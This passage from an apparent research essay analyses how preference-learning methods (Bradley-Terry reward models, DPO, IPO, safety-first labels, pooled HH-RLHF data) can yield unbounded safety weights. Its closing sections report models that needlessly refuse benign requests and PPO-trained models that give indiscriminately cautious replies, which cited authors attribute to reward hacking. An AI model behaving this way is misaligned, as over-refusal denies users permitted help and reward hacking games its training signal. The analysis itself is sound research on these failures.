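*A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) distinguishes two regimes for logistic regression. The paper recounts that gradient descent converges to a unique finite solution if the training loss is strongly convex, whereas on separable data only the direction of the weights converges. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified that direction for linear models. It is the direction of the maximum-margin solution,

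$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top z_i \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i.$$

Among all weight vectors of a given length, this direction makes the smallest score difference in the data as large as possible.

The length of the weight vector grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. For example, with one weight and one pair whose feature difference is 1, the gradient is $\sigma(-w)$, which is close to $e^{-w}$ once $w$ is large. Solving $dw/dt = e^{-w}$ gives $w \approx \log t$, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the weight.

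With the eighty pairs from the previous section, the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness depends on when training stops. Gradient descent on the average loss, with both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, gives a safety weight of about 6.7 after 10,000 steps, 9.0 after 100,000 and 11.3 after a million. The helpfulness weight stays near 1.10, so the exchange rate rises from roughly 6 points of helpfulness to 8 and then 10.

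Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise gives finite weights. Larger weights increase the loss on any held-out pair the model ranks wrongly, so these mistakes limit how far training should go. But if the safe response also wins every held-out comparison, none of the mistakes concerns safety. The safety weight is then whatever size it has reached when errors on other features end the training. Soudry and colleagues also point out that the direction of the weights can keep improving while the held-out loss rises, so the best stopping time for ranking may not be the best one for the size of the scores.

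### The exchange rate that maximum margin selects

Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to the altered version of the eighty pairs, in which the more helpful response wins all 40 of the equally safe comparisons and the separation is complete. The constraints on the safety weight $s$ and the helpfulness weight $h$ are

$$s - h \ge 1, \qquad s + h \ge 1, \qquad h \ge 1.$$

The shortest vector that satisfies them is $s = 2$, $h = 1$. Of all the exchange rates above 1 that fit these choices, gradient descent converges to 2.

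More generally, let $g$ be the largest helpfulness lead that a safe response overcame, and let $\delta$ be the smallest helpfulness gap among the equally safe pairs. The constraints that matter are then $\delta h \ge 1$ and $s - gh \ge 1$. They give $h = 1/\delta$ and $s = 1 + g/\delta$, and so an exchange rate of

$$\frac{s}{h} = g + \delta.$$

This number depends on the most extreme pairs in the dataset. Adding a single pair in which raters chose the safer response despite the other's three-point lead would raise the fitted rate from 2 to 4, even though the raters' values had not changed.

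Convergence to this direction is slow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the error in the direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, even when the steps are so large that the loss does not fall steadily. Convergence with such large steps is a property of the logistic loss and may not hold for other losses. The component of the weights along the maximum-margin direction keeps growing, while the other components settle at finite values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly an increase in the length of the weight vector, with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

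These theorems apply directly to a linear layer on frozen features, which is only part of what developers train. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth, for losses whose tails fall faster than any power, and shows that it fails for heavier tails. Soudry and colleagues also cover the training of one layer inside a deep network, under restrictive conditions. A full reward model is nonlinear, its features change during training, and developers usually train it with adaptive optimisers such as Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The loss still has no minimum at finite weights for any network that can separate its data and scale up its scores, but training may not lead to the exchange rate that maximum margin selects.

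### When a surface cue wins together with quality

The optimiser also determines how the model divides credit between features that win together. Suppose that in every pair the better response is also longer, and the feature difference is always $(1,3)$, with 1 for quality and 3 for length, in whatever units the network represents them. Gradient descent starting from zero can only move the weights along this vector, so they stay in the ratio 1 to 3. Quality and length then contribute to the score difference in the ratio $1 \times 1$ to $3 \times 3$, so length gets 90% of the credit. The model will wrongly rank a pair in which the better response is one unit higher in quality but three units shorter.

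Adding one pair in which quality wins at equal length changes the maximum-margin solution to $(1,0)$, which ignores length. But training may end long before the model gets close to this solution. With a thousand of the original pairs, one new pair and a learning rate of 0.1, the model still scores the longer, worse response higher after a million steps.

Real preference data are less one-sided. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite earlier findings that the longer response is chosen in 56–63% of comparisons across open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents each correct and incorrect response in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. On the Easy split the correct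 response has the richer style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the incorrect response has the richer style.

The model ranked 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs correctly, so on Hard pairs it did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on each split, and computed weights intended to worsen performance on Easy and improve it on Hard. Retraining with these weights raised accuracy on Hard to 56.6% and lowered accuracy on Easy to 73.6%, while overall accuracy went from 66.9% to 66.4%. Models with almost the same overall accuracy can therefore rely on style to very different degrees.

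The correction had a safety-related side effect. On harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy on the Easy split dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Their method had reduced the weight of these pairs because the chosen response was both longer and more helpful. Restoring the original weights recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Using a target with separate goals for five kinds of prompt nearly eliminated the drop but improved accuracy on the Hard split less, to 52.6%.

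This is evidence that training data and optimiser jointly determine how much a model relies on a cue, but it is not a clean test of maximum-margin bias, because the reweighting changed the data and swapped the labels of 5.3% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench both to define the correction and to measure its effect. On a second benchmark, which they consulted when choosing settings, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. The same weights worked about as well on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, but improved the Hard score by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

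### Unanimous preferences in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the policy $\pi$ (the language model viewed as a distribution over responses) that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

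Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy. For a winning response $y^w$ and a losing one $y^l$, define

$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}{\pi(y^l\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}.$$

The reward difference is $\beta\Delta$, and the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

If raters prefer $y^w$ with probability $p$, the best fit has $\beta\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. As $p$ approaches 1, the right-hand side goes to infinity, so the policy's probability of producing the losing response goes to zero at any finite $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a preference of 62% multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by about 150 relative to the reference model, and a preference of 99% multiplies them by about $10^{20}$.

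Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, with finite data, the reward difference diverges for every pair, whatever the true preferences, if each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. In their analysis, $\beta$ can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but cannot change the solution.

Training may not make the winning response more likely, because the loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. Suppose the reference model gives both responses the same probability and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that produces the winner 99% of the time and the loser 1% of the time has a loss of 0.49. A policy that gives the winner a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the loser $10^{-30}$, and almost always produces a third response that no rater has seen, has a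 loss of 0.004. Fisch and colleagues show that the global minimisers include policies that put nearly all their probability on responses absent from the training data.

Conventional RLHF starts from the same likelihood but uses it to train an intermediate reward model, whose scores are finite when training stops. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) recounts Azar and colleagues' argument that removing the reward model removes an important source of regularisation.

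### Losses with a finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a square:

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ plays the role that $\beta$ did. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the loss as $(\beta\Delta - 1)^2$, which has the same minimum if $\beta = 2\tau$. A gap larger than the target now raises the loss. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target multiplies the odds by about 150, whereas DPO on a unanimous preference would keep increasing them without limit.

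The target follows from IPO's objective, which is the probability of beating a response from a fixed policy, minus the KL penalty. Because a probability can't exceed 1, always winning adds only a bounded amount to this objective. If the fixed policy produces two responses equally often and the first always beats the second, their average win probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The target is the difference, 0.5, divided by $\tau$. Calandriello and colleagues extended IPO to train on responses that the current model generates and a preference model labels. The resulting policy is the equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each policy is rewarded for producing the preferred response and penalised for moving away from the reference model.

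IPO makes the gap finite but does not estimate how large it should be. A flexible model with one label per pair can bring every $\Delta$ to exactly $1/(2\tau)$, including pairs on which raters would have split 55 to 45. Applying the squared loss to the two weights of the eighty-pair example gives an exchange rate of 4 for any $\tau$. If the safe responses had won against helpfulness leads of three points instead of one, with everything else unchanged (including the three-point leads for the safe responses that were more helpful), the rate would be 20. The Bradley-Terry likelihood gives no upper limit on the rate in either case. The squared loss gives one because it treats all unanimous wins as equally large, which shrinks the helpfulness weight when helpfulness varies widely across them.

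Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues propose, takes the target from an explicit reward model $\hat r$:

$$\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \beta\Delta\big)^2,$$

with $\Delta$ now comparing $y_1$ to $y_2$. Different pairs can have different targets, and the pairs need no human labels. With sufficiently diverse pairs, minimising this loss is equivalent to solving the usual RLHF problem. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable reward model, and one fitted to separated data has gaps that depend on when its training stopped. Their extension therefore uses a family of plausible reward models and trains the policy to do well under the worst of them.

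In their experiments, distillation did about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased. So IPO's finite target was not enough on its own to protect against biased data. Other ways of limiting the scores, such as weight decay and label smoothing, raise the same question of what determines the limit.

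### Near-certain preferences and unseen pairs

Poorly determined gaps can matter even when every ranking in the training data is right. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analysed how a preference model's prediction for one pair responds to small changes in its probabilities for others. In the Bradley-Terry model, score differences add up, so the probabilities for two pairs determine the third. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $k$,

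$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} + \log\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}.$$

The derivative is large when the known preference is close to certain and the inferred one is close to even.

Suppose raters compared two safe responses, A and B, only with the same unsafe response. A won 99% of the time and B 98%. The model infers that A beats B with probability 0.67. If it instead learned 98.01% for A's win over the unsafe response, the inferred probability would be 0.50, and if it learned 99.99%, the probability would be 0.995. (Xu and Kankanhalli use the same figures but print about 0.96 for the last case, which their formula gives for a learned probability near 99.9%.)

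The two learned values, 3.9 and 9.2, are far apart as scores but give nearly the same probability. If A always won, raising the score from 3.9 to 9.2 would reduce the loss on that pair by only 0.02, and gradient descent on that pair alone would take about 200 times as long to reach 9.2 as to reach 3.9. Small differences in training could therefore determine how the model ranks two safe responses that no rater compared directly.

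Xu and Kankanhalli tested this with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples that compared them. They varied the share in which the second beat the third from 0 to 1, and included no examples comparing the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in the data moved the trained model's preference on that missing pair from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts high sensitivity, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to existing biases in the language model and difficulties in optimisation. They conclude that developers must either accept lower robustness or weaken strong preferences. They also show that models of rankings over three or more options are less sensitive, but such rankings cost more to collect.

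### Large margins and poorly determined scores

Strong preferences look more favourable in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), which identifies two factors that affect how often a fitted model ranks new pairs correctly. One is the margin, the absolute difference between the true scores of the two responses. If the model's error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin, the ranking is right. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the score differences that matter at test time. For a linear model, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. When connectivity is low, two reward models can agree closely on the training pairs and still differ greatly elsewhere.

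Their bound on accuracy has the form

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the connectivity, $D$ is a constant and $C$ grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with more data. Larger margins allow a larger $k$, which makes the subtracted term smaller.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the two factors on real data. They trained four linear reward models on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They then evaluated all four on the same general-purpose UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had labelled.

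| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets, which emphasise safety comparisons, had larger margins but lower connectivity and accuracy than SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences. With only four datasets, this pattern is suggestive at best, and differences in subject matter could explain it equally well. The margins are also not calibrated to the test labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 10 means a win probability of 99.995%, yet these models ranked only 74% to 82% of the pairs correctly.

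Like Li and Xu, Pukdee and colleagues assume bounded scores. The range matters because the curvature of the logistic loss determines how precisely we can estimate a score difference from data. It is 0.25 at a difference of 0, about 0.0025 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10. Pukdee and colleagues found a related trade-off in simulations, where multiplying all the true scores by a constant increased the margins but reduced connectivity. Choosing better comparisons then improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

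The two analyses are compatible because they concern different pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that a large true margin helps the model rank a pair, since even a substantial error leaves the order intact. Xu and Kankanhalli describe a sensitivity that arises when the model has to rank a close pair by subtracting two large, imprecise differences. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the maximum-margin result to explain why separating models can classify new cases well. That explanation also concerns the order of the scores, whereas the exchange rate depends on the size of the gaps between them.

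## How does the problem arise when raters judge both helpfulness and harm?

Whether safety wins every comparison depends partly on how developers turn human judgments into labels. They can use a rule that puts safety first, collect helpfulness and harm comparisons as two separate tasks, or pool raters who have different priorities. A safety-first rule guarantees separation. Combining separate tasks or mixed raters can hide it, because some choices then favor the safer response and others favor the less safe one. The resulting safety weight is finite, but it doesn't describe the trade-off any rater makes.

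### Labels that put safety first

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used a safety-first rule as a baseline, which they call DPO-safe-first. They applied it to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 82,000 pairs with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness and a safe or unsafe flag on each response. The rule merges these into one label per pair:

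$$y^w = \begin{cases} \text{the more helpful response} & \text{if both responses are safe},\\ \text{the more harmless response} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the reward model has a safety feature equal to 1 for responses flagged safe and 0 for the rest. When exactly one response in a pair is safe, the rule picks it, however unhelpful it is. Giving the safety feature a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0 therefore contradicts no label. If the data contain even one such pair, the labels are separated and the safety feature's weight has no finite estimate.

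The separation is quasi-complete if no weighting of the remaining features fits all the pairs that are tied on the flag. Noise in the helpfulness judgments is enough to cause this, but it can also happen without noise because the rule's criterion differs between safe and unsafe pairs. Suppose there are 60 pairs of safe responses in which the winner is one point more helpful and one grade less harmless (slightly ruder, for example), and 40 pairs of unsafe responses in which the winner is one grade more harmless and one point less helpful. The feature differences in the two groups are exact opposites, so any weighting that favors the winners in one group favors the losers in the other. The fit sets the helpfulness weight minus the harmlessness weight to $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. With 40 safe pairs and 60 unsafe ones, it would be −0.41. The finite weights therefore depend on the mix of pairs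 in the dataset, even though the rule is the same. A network that can weight helpfulness differently in safe and unsafe responses could fit both groups, and the separation might then be complete.

An infinite weight on the flag comes from the rule for combining the raters' judgments, not from the raters' own priorities. They judged which response was more helpful and which was more harmless, but nobody asked them which consideration should take priority. The rule put harmlessness first, so it discarded the helpfulness judgment in every mixed pair.

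The reward model may not receive the flag as an input. It then has to infer safety from the text, and it will sometimes infer that the wrong response is safer. If this happens in 5% of mixed pairs, the inferred feature loses 5% of its comparisons and, with everything else equal, its weight is $\log(95/5) \approx 2.9$. With errors in 1% of pairs, the weight is 4.6. Both weights are finite, but they measure how well the model recognises what the annotators flagged. The labels still contain no exchange rate between helpfulness and safety.

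Liang and colleagues also tested bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO), which in its original form extends the squared IPO loss to two criteria. It gives each pair a finite target that depends on which responses are safe. When the bias constant in its formula is one half, the more helpful of two safe responses should lead the other, and a safe response should lead an unsafe one by twice as much. If both are unsafe, the less helpful one should lead. Here too the developer chooses the size of the safety advantage, but does so as an explicit number.

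### Two tasks in one dataset

The 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are split into a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part, and each pair records only which response the rater chose. Responses that refuse the request may win nearly every comparison in the harmlessness part and lose nearly every one in the helpfulness part.

Let $w$ be the weight on refusing. Suppose refusals win all $n_S$ harmlessness pairs in which only one response refuses, and lose all $n_H$ such helpfulness pairs. Fitted separately, the two parts give weights of plus and minus infinity. Pooled, they give

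$$\ell(w) = n_S \log\sigma(w) + n_H\log\sigma(-w), \qquad \hat w = \log\frac{n_S}{n_H}.$$

With equal numbers of the two kinds of pairs, the weight is zero, as if raters did not care about refusals. With three times as many helpfulness pairs, it is −1.10. The labels overlap and the estimate has an ordinary, valid standard error, but its value depends only on how many pairs of each kind the developers collected.

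This assumes that the model treats a refusal the same way whatever the request. A more flexible model can give refusals one weight on harmful requests and another on harmless ones. It does this by multiplying a feature of the request by a feature of the response, because a feature of the request alone would cancel out of the score difference. Refusals then win every comparison on harmful requests and lose every comparison on harmless ones, so the separation returns and the two weights diverge in opposite directions. If the model can recognise harmful requests, developers want it to behave this way.

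The model may use another feature that distinguishes the two parts, such as alarming words in the request. Suppose such words occur in 900 of the harmlessness pairs, where the refusal wins, and in 100 of the helpfulness pairs, where it loses. The weight on refusing when these words occur is then $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, which gives refusals a 90% chance of winning even when the request is innocent. If the helpfulness part contains no such words, the weight has no upper limit. So whether a harmless request containing alarming words gets an answer depends on how many such requests the helpfulness raters saw.

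### Fifty-four reward models

To test what happens when one model learns from both parts, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part and both together, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They started from six small language models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2), the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated every run with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models. They trained all the weights for two epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

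They then evaluated the models on existing benchmarks, including XSTest, which contains requests that a model should refuse and innocent requests with alarming words. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. The figures below are percentages of items, averaged over the models.

| Items | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.67 | 11.51 | 86.08 |
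| XSTest, should answer | 5.76 | 91.36 | 63.91 |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 95.78 | 0.22 | 41.56 |
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 99.00 | 18.67 | 87.00 |

The harmless-only models preferred the refusal on 99% of the requests they should refuse, but also on 94% of those they should answer. They had learned to favour refusing almost regardless of the request. The helpful-only models preferred the refusal on only 12% and 9% of these requests, respectively.

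This opposition extends beyond safety. On the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the helpful-only models were right 87% of the time and the harmless-only models 18%, far worse than guessing. On one set of trick questions from LLMBar, where the wrong response only looks helpful, the helpful-only models scored 23% and the harmless-only models 74%. The two accuracies often add up to roughly 100%, as they would if the two kinds of model ranked most pairs in opposite order. One broad feature, such as how fully a response engages with the request, could produce this pattern if it had a positive weight in one kind of model and a negative weight in the other.

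The mixed models were in between, and they could partly tell which requests to refuse. On XSTest, they preferred the refusal for 86% of the requests they should refuse and 36% of those they should answer. They were right on about 72% of all 404 items, compared with 61% for the helpful-only models and 41% for the harmless-only ones. Across all eight safety tasks, most of which reward refusing, the harmless-only models were right about 71% of the time and the mixed models about 61%. On dangerous requests, the mixed models usually preferred the response that complied.

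Tanwar and Atanasova measure what joint training loses with *retention*, the share of items the mixed model gets right among those that at least one of the two single-objective models gets right. Average retention was 0.62 on the safety tasks and 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks. These figures make the loss look larger than it is. When the two single-objective models rank most pairs in opposite order, one of them is right on almost every item, so retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy. A retention of 1 would require the mixed model to do as well as always picking the correct single-objective model for each item.

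The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero, even on items they ranked correctly. Pooling opposed labels should have this effect, since conflicting choices keep the weights small. But scores on separable data also grow with training time, and the checkpoints were selected for accuracy, so some of the difference could be due to when training stopped. Tanwar and Atanasova regard the smaller scores as a loss of calibration, but smaller scores may be more accurate for models that misrank about a third of new pairs.

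Their experiments on the models' internals support the idea of one feature with two opposite signs. They switched off the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each task. In the harmless-only models, this lowered accuracy on the XSTest requests to refuse by 27 points and raised it on the requests to answer by 27 points, as if a single preference for refusing had weakened. The helpful-only and harmless-only models shared about half the selected neurons, compared with 30% for a random selection. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores on safety tasks by 10 points, while switching off those specific to one objective lowered them by about one point or less.

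They also copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. On safety tasks, the two sets of activations usually pushed accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 (random neurons scored 0.375). On helpfulness tasks the score was close to zero, so there is little evidence of conflict there.

These results are good evidence that the two tasks interfere with each other and that refusing is close to a dominant feature within the harmlessness part, but they don't prove separation. Benchmark accuracy measures how often the refusal scored higher, not by how much, and a moderately large finite weight could rank 99% of items the same way. Separation also depends on the choices in the training data, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not count how often a refusal lost there.

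Interference may also shrink as models grow. When trained and tested on HH-RLHF, the smallest SmolLM2 scored about 70% on validation pairs with either part of the dataset alone and 64% with both. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored about 74% and 73%. Larger models may better distinguish which task a pair came from. But the GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and all six models are far smaller than those developers now use.

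### How predictable are the HH-RLHF labels?

The labels in HH-RLHF are hard to predict, whereas a good reward model should predict them almost perfectly if refusing or some other feature decided every comparison. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, evaluated ten language models on the dataset. The models' ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. The share of pairs ranked correctly, a more direct measure because scores for different prompts have no common zero, ranged from 60% to 72%.

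Oprea and Bâra then gave the models four extra features: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses, and how similar it is to the prompt. The best model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Adding only toxicity raised it to 0.80, while adding only the refusal indicator raised it to 0.76. Knowing which response refuses therefore helps very little in the pooled data. This could be because refusing rarely matters, or because refusals win in one part of the data and lose in the other.

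Reward models can misrank even pairs they trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an open reward model with 435 million parameters whose training data included HH-RLHF. The model ranked 74% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 57% for an earlier version that had not trained on them. Because it misranked the other 26%, it had not separated its training data, although a larger network or longer training might.

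These results make complete separation by any simple feature implausible. They are weaker evidence against quasi-complete separation. In the eighty-pair example, safety never loses, yet the best possible model predicts only 70 of the 80 choices. If safety differed in just a fifth of pairs and won all of them, while the other pairs were 65% predictable, overall accuracy would be

$$0.2 + 0.8\times 0.65 = 0.72,$$

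which is what Oprea and Bâra's best model achieved without the extra features.

Many HH-RLHF pairs seem to be ties. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 label every response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs these labels gave no reason to prefer either response. In the rest, humans often rejected the response GPT-4 preferred. On pairs that the reward model misordered both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time. GPT-4's preference combined both criteria and gave helpfulness priority when they conflicted, so its disagreements with humans don't show exactly how often the safer response loses.

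Their regression of the reward model's scores on 19 features labelled by GPT-4 gives a better indication of the safety weight. Harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones with the other features held constant. In the Bradley-Terry model, that advantage gives the harmless response an 89% chance of winning, which is far from certain. Before training on HH-RLHF, the harmlessness coefficient was −0.85. Errors in GPT-4's labels would tend to pull the estimate towards zero, and the estimate averages over both parts of the dataset, so the weight within the harmlessness part could be much larger.

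A direct test would take every pair in which exactly one response is flagged unsafe and count how often the rater chose that response. HH-RLHF doesn't support this test because it has no flags on individual responses. PKU-SafeRLHF has them, but its raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. We could count how often the unsafe response was judged more helpful, which would show how often the two criteria conflict but not how raters would resolve the conflict.

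### Raters with different priorities

Some of the unpredictability may come from disagreement between raters. Oprea and Bâra note that some annotators favour strict refusals while others appreciate a helpful redirection, though they do not measure how many prefer each. If the dataset does not record which rater made each choice, these differences can hide a dominant feature even when everyone performs the same task.

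Suppose 60% of raters always choose the safe response. The other 40% make trade-offs, with a safety weight of 2 and a helpfulness weight of 1 per point, an exchange rate of 2. When the unsafe response is $k$ points more helpful, the safe one wins with probability

$$P(k) = 0.6 + 0.4\,\sigma(2-k).$$

This figure is 89% at a gap of one point, 71% at three, and just over 60% at six or nine. It never falls below 60% because the strict raters never switch, however large the gap.

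A Bradley-Terry model with one safety weight and one helpfulness weight cannot reproduce that floor, because its probabilities fall to zero as the gap grows. It can still fit a narrow range of data well. If the developers collect only pairs with gaps of one and three points, a model fitted to unlimited data has a safety weight of 2.73 and a helpfulness weight of 0.62, an exchange rate of about 4.4. With gaps of six and nine points, the rate is about 52. Neither rate describes any rater in the sample, since the strict group has no finite rate and the others have a rate of 2.

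Fitting a separate model to each group would reveal their disagreement, because the strict group's choices are separated and the other group's overlap. When the groups are pooled, the second group's choices keep a weight finite that would have no finite estimate from the strict group alone. This disagreement is about the weights themselves, unlike the personal biases in Sun and colleagues' account of the Bradley-Terry model, so its size depends on the pair being compared.

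Pooling can also put responses in an order that most raters reject, even when each response has its own score. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a thorough unsafe answer, a weaker unsafe answer and a refusal. 60% of raters rank them in that order, and the other 40% put the refusal first and the weaker answer last. If every pairing occurs equally often, the thorough answer wins 80% of its comparisons, the refusal 40% and the weaker answer 30%. Pooling therefore ranks the refusal above the weaker answer, although 60% of raters prefer the weaker answer.

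The maximum-likelihood fit makes each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so when all pairings are equally common, the fitted scores rank responses by total wins. The thorough answer scores 1.24, the refusal 0 and the weaker answer −0.30, although 60% of raters prefer the weaker answer to the refusal. The refusal scores higher than the weaker answer because strict raters always prefer it to the thorough answer, while the weaker answer always loses to the thorough answer.

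Developers can detect a minority of raters who always choose the safer response if they record rater identities and give each rater several pairs in which safety and helpfulness conflict. Without identities, the only sign of this minority is that the more helpful response's win rate levels off as the helpfulness gap grows. Careless answers also make win rates level off, so developers cannot distinguish the two causes from the shape of the curve alone.

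### From a safety weight to a needless refusal

Even with an unbounded safety weight, a model refuses harmless requests only if there is some doubt about whether the helpful answer is safe. If the reward model correctly marks both the answer and a refusal as safe, the safety terms cancel and helpfulness determines which scores higher, as in the limiting model.

Suppose an answer is five points more helpful than a refusal, with a helpfulness weight of 1.10, and the reward model wrongly marks answers of this kind as unsafe with probability $p$. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so (leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the reference model) the language model should answer only if

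$$5.5 > s\,p,$$

where $s$ is the safety weight. With a weight of 10, it should answer unless the risk of a false alarm exceeds 55%. With a weight of 100 the threshold is 5.5%, and with 1,000 it is 0.55%. As the weight grows, ever smaller risks of a false alarm are enough to make refusing the better policy. The raters' choices could be equally compatible with all three weights.

The same thing happens even without false alarms if the reward model's safety feature is continuous. If an answer scores 0.02 below a refusal on a scale from 0 to 1, it loses to the refusal once the feature's weight exceeds 275, even if no person would see a difference in safety.

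The rewards from Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models would encourage this behaviour, since the models preferred a refusal on 94% of innocent XSTest requests. But Tanwar and Atanasova did not train a language model on these rewards. The harmlessness data may also contain few cases where refusing was the wrong choice, which would be a simpler explanation for the result than the size of the weight.

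Liang and colleagues measured refusals by giving each trained language model 817 benign questions from TruthfulQA and having GPT-4o grade every reply from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal). GPT-4o also rated harmlessness from 1 to 10 on a separate set of prompts. All the models in this table started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Average refusal grade | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 0.212 | 8.4 |
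| Reward Soup | 0.189 | 8.6 |
| Preference Vector | 0.101 | 8.0 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.067 | 6.5 |
| BFPO | 0.065 | 5.9 |

Safe-RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Reward Soup averages the weights of two language models, one trained for each goal. Both use reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues' own method, Preference Vector, trains two models for each goal, one on the original labels and one on the reversed labels. It then adds the differences in their parameters to a base model.

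DPO-safe-first gives safety absolute priority in its labels, yet it refused benign questions about a third as often as Safe-RLHF. This counts against a simple link from separated labels to needless refusals. But DPO-safe-first was also much less harmless, so it may have refused less only because training changed its behaviour less. The three most harmless methods also refused most.

The training algorithm mattered much more than the choice among these methods. Liang and colleagues built a second version of Preference Vector using PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, instead of DPO. The refusal grade rose from 0.10 to 0.70 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.16 to 0.71 on Llama 3.2 3B, and from 0.26 to 0.83 on Mistral 7B. They suspect reward hacking, in which the language model learns to give very cautious replies indiscriminately because such replies earn high harmlessness scores.

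A large safety weight would increase the reward for that strategy, but so would any reward model that overrates caution, and PPO may exploit such errors more thoroughly than DPO whatever the weight. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would need to change only the safety weight and count refusals on benign requests. Liang and colleagues varied the strength of their harmlessness vector but reported its effect on helpfulness, harmlessness and general knowledge, not on refusals.

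## What have choice researchers found when people decide on a single attribute?

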